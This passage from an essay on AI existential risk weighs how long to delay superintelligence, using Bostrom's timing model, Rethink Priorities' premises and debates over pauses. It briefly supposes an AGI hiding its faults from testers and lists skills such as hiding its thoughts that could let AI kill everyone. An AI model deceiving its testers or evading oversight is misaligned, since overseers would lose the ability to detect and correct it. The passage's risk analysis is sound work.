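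Thorstad mainly criticizes reasons for expecting risk to fall that do not involve AI, such as growing wealth or space colonies. AI could meet the timing condition more easily, since the transition might take years or decades. The size condition is harder to meet because it depends on protection that nobody has designed yet. People have good reason to act even without settling this, because a 20% chance of catastrophe in their own century threatens them and their children, whatever happens in the next thousand years.

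In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, broke the AI version of the argument into 18 premises it may need. Six are claims that AI is a serious danger now and that nothing else will destroy humanity first. Five are claims that aligned AI would lower the risk and keep it low. Another five are about whether the future would be good, including for animals and digital minds, and the last two are about ethics, such as whether lives in the far future count almost as much as present ones.

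Rethink Priorities gives the whole argument a low probability. As an illustration, if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that these figures are easy to misread, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are connected. For example, an AI able to prevent pandemics would probably also be good at finding secret AI projects. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. At 90% each, it would be 15%.

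Only five premises on the list concern whether the risk would fall; most concern how valuable the future would be or how dangerous the present is. Aligned AI must be able to handle the other existential risks, stop misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely, never come under the control of people who would misuse it, and let no unforeseen danger get past it. Again assuming independence, the chance that all five premises hold is 24% if each is 75% likely, and 59% if each is 90% likely.

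Better alignment research would raise several of these probabilities. It would raise the probability of the premise about who controls the AI much less, because an AI that obeys its owner more reliably is also more useful to an owner who wants to rule.

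## How long to wait before building superintelligence

Waiting would give people time to find out whether a superintelligence would be aligned, and to agree on who should control it. It would also prolong other dangers, including those from AI systems that companies already run and do not fully trust. And people would keep dying of diseases that an aligned superintelligence might have cured. The best length of wait depends on how these harms compare with the safety that each extra year adds.

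### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. This amounts to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it existed, and that a misaligned one would kill everybody. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

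If the launch is very dangerous, a year's delay doesn't have to reduce the risk as much to be worthwhile, because launching early saves people only if the launch goes well. If the chance of universal death is *p*, the delay has to cut it by about 0.75 × (1 − *p*) percentage points.

| Chance of universal death if people launch now | Cut that justifies a year's delay | The same cut as a share of the risk |
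|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.1% |

People who think the danger is great therefore need very little progress in safety research to justify waiting. Someone who puts the risk at 5% needs research to remove a seventh of that risk within the year.

The threshold is lower if superintelligence is less likely to deliver its benefits, and higher if waiting exposes people to other dangers. If there is only a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would prevent these deaths, the threshold falls from 0.75 points to 0.25. If waiting exposes everyone to an extra 1% chance of extinction from something else, such as an engineered pandemic, it rises from 0.75 points to about 1.75.

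Counting future people makes a bigger difference. If all future generations together matter nine times as much as everyone alive today, the deaths during a year's delay are only 0.075% of what extinction would destroy, so the threshold falls to 0.075 points. But other existential risks would destroy the same future, so they count in full. A background risk of 0.1% a year raises the threshold to about 0.175 points. The more the future matters, the more the decision depends on how the risk from AI compares with other existential risks. Bostrom cites a similar rule from a 2021 model by Binder, which says people should launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard.

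Even a long delay can be justified. At the present rate, about 7% of the people alive today would die within ten years. If Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates are right, Plan A's delay to 2040 would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 35 percentage points.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive now, judged by the length and quality of their lives. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He had planned a second analysis, on how to minimize existential risk, but says in a preface that he may never write it.

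He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With an aligned one, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

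(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. This startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice between now and never is also artificial, since people can launch later. Bostrom therefore lets the risk at launch fall over time, from *p*₀ today to *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. He writes *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ for the rate afterward (1/1,400). Life expectancy is then highest if people launch after

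*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or at once if this is negative. Put another way, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch comes at a risk of about 19%.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a discount rate, which makes each year of life count 3% less than the year before. The second is the assumption that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. The third is risk aversion, which means that people value their first extra decades more than later ones. The table gives the best length of time to wait in each version.

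| Risk today | Share of risk removed each year | Years of life only | With discounting | Discounting and a better life | Discounting, a better life and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
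| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Most waits are under ten years. The longest come when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research is fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit. If research is very slow and the risk is moderate, more people die during the wait than the added safety would save.

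Discounting matters most when safety research is slow. At a 3% discount rate, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and a life of 40 years is worth 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. If the risk is 50% and there is no prospect of reducing it, discounting changes the best choice in the model from launching at once to never launching.

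Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. If the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is about 8 months, when the risk is 19%. With a more realistic death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years, when the risk is 6%. The best wait is probably a little shorter than that, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. Someone who accepts Bostrom's ethics can reasonably want a much longer delay than the ones in his tables.

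The best timing also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so a one-year delay that cuts the risk of universal death by 0.1 percentage points is worth it for them. The same delay is clearly not worth it for someone so ill that they have a 20% chance of dying this year. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor one too. He thinks younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels out many grandparents' willingness to wait for their grandchildren's sake.

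### When a pause is worth most

A month of safety research may be worth much more at some times than at others. Bostrom expects the best time to be just after AGI is built and before people use it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like, and could use its abilities in their own work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

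In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now. For the first 3.6 months, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

If AGI is still years away, then in the model it is often best to get there faster, so that people can pause sooner at the point where a pause helps most. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In late 2026, the first half of that advice is of little use. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nothing slows development. If the leading company has not solved alignment by then, Jurkovic thinks avoiding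 catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months.

The windfall is an assumption, and much depends on it. In recent experiments, AI agents have quickly reduced faults that researchers can measure, which gives the assumption some support. But a finished AGI might be able to hide its faults from its testers. And if, as MIRI expects, the worst problems appear only when a mistake could be fatal, the burst of progress would be on the wrong problems.

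The best pause also depends on the death rate at the time. If dangers from near-AGI systems doubled the death rate, the best pause for a 20% starting risk in the same scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to about 7 months. If medicine found a way to stop aging without AGI, the best pause for a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. Bostrom thinks the first change is more likely, because new treatments take years to test and distribute.

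People would also learn during the pause, so they should not fix its length in advance. Bostrom also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario above, someone who starts out unsure of the risk waits 3.9 years on average without tests and 5.1 years when responding to them. Responding to the tests lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, tests bring the launch forward by two years. These modest gains depend on decision-makers being willing to stop when a system fails, and companies in a race may not be.

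### How much risk greater wealth could justify

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to reduce that risk. In their best case, aligned AI does all the work and the economy grows about as fast as the supply of chips and robots, perhaps 20 to 30% a year.

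Even so, with a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to avoid a small chance of extinction. If nobody could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. The only assumption Growiec and Prettner find that overturns this result is that people's well-being can rise without limit as they consume more. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

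A simplified calculation shows why risk aversion matters so much. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of well-being, and a year at *c* times today's income is worth

5 + (1 − *c*^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1),

where γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. At γ = 1, the formula becomes 5 + ln *c*. The table gives the largest one-off risk of death a person would accept in order to become richer.

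| Risk aversion (γ) | To become 100 times richer | To become a million times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, and a person who is 100 times richer is already close to it, so more growth cannot justify more risk. These figures also overstate how much risk is worth taking, because people would probably become richer over time without taking it.

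Bostrom reaches a more permissive answer mainly because he counts years of life. A tenth car adds little to a person's happiness, but a healthy year at age 200 might be as good as one at 30. He allows for diminishing returns, but at a much lower rate (0.26), taken from research on how people value their health. He also notes that in a 2024 model by the economist Jones, the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI can reduce mortality. So the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on a cure for aging than on wealth. Growiec and Prettner's planner also gives weight to the well-being that humanity would lose after extinction, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

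### The case for pausing now

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, estimates a chance of about 50% that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that the time to pause is now.

Irving's 50% is a rough figure that reflects several basic disagreements about AI, which he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he argues that an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination among agents. Companies deliberately train AI for skills close to all four. The July agents were already good at hacking and at working together, although their planning was often poor.

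Other estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers a catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

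The case for waiting does not depend on an exact estimate of the risk. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today when research in that year removes 1% of the risk, or even slightly less. If the risk is 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, research has to remove about 7% of the risk. Irving's critics would therefore have to show either that the risk is very small or that a pause would hardly improve safety.

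In a 2024 TIME profile, Irving called alignment a solvable problem but said that progress was slow. If it stayed slow during a pause, the pause would have to be long. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50%, it is best to wait nine years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, but not to wait at all if it removes only a hundredth. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait in both cases, as long as other existential risks stayed low.

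Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls. Gan's scenario implies that safety research at full speed cuts the risk from any given model by roughly 60% a year, but its forecasters still expect aligning superintelligence to take many years. A pause might also make the risk fall faster, since a company that stopped training stronger models could move many of its researchers to safety research.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan in which one leading company stops capabilities research on its own terms, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others do not follow. Irving was replying to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which criticizes the idea that every responsible company must stop at once, whatever its rivals do. Alexander would most like a worldwide pause that lasts for decades. If that is impossible, he wants the careful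 companies to save their lead for the last months before superintelligence, when the AI available for alignment research will be most useful.

A conditional pause reduces the conflict between the two plans but does not remove it. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for two months has only four months left for the final stage. The early pause is worth losing two months if it has a good chance of persuading others, but if it has almost no chance, Alexander's advice is better.

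### Whether a pause would ever end

A pause would do much more harm if it never ended, and wolajacy expects that it never would. An AI winter would follow, in which only Moore's law, the gradual improvement of computer chips, would still drive progress. Never building superintelligence would be fatal too, according to wolajacy, who writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Anyone who calls the present the best chance people will ever have must also assume that a later attempt would be no safer, or not enough safer to justify the risk of never making one.

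If computing power grew only as fast as Moore's law, AI progress would slow but not stop for good. AI Futures puts growth in the world's computing power for AI at 2.8-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes about four and a half years. Growiec and Prettner put Moore's law at 20 to 30% a year, so the same increase would take about 18 to 25 years. Many people alive today would die because of a delay that long, though better algorithms would shorten it.

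Bostrom explains more convincingly how a temporary pause could become permanent. Someone who has decided to go swimming may stop at the edge of the cold water and keep putting it off for another minute. Leaders may similarly intend to launch superintelligence eventually but always prefer not to do it today. This could happen even if they are all rational, because the people in charge are seldom very old or very ill, so each new generation of leaders may find it prudent to wait a few more decades.

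Competition would normally end such delays, since somebody else would go ahead. Bostrom therefore thinks a delay is most likely to become permanent when a single dominant power or an international body controls the timing. Pauses by the companies themselves carry the least risk of this, because they end when a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer, especially if it came from a mass movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced treaty could last longest, because there would be nowhere left to carry on the work, so the arrangements that best prevent a race are also the most likely to become permanent.

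In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) finds this worry bizarre. She compares it to someone on fire not wanting the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as wonderful as its supporters believe. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

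A pause on building superintelligence seems more likely to end too early than to last forever. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and agreed on rules for resuming them the next year. Bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted for decades, but few people want to clone themselves, and no country fears that a rival will gain a military advantage from cloning. People could gain far more money and power from superintelligence. AI Futures thinks its own treaty has about an even chance of collapsing or badly weakening before 2040.

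People should accept a greater chance of a pause becoming permanent when the risk from superintelligence is higher. Suppose a pause would halve the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Suppose also, as wolajacy does, that never building it is about as bad as extinction. If the pause cuts the risk from 50% to 25%, it is worth it as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 33%. If it cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, that chance has to be below about 5%.

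The second assumption strongly favors wolajacy's argument. After a permanent pause, people would go on living ordinary lives and having children, and they could still change their minds. Anyone who values that future would consider a permanent pause a much smaller loss than extinction, so they can accept a considerably higher *q*.
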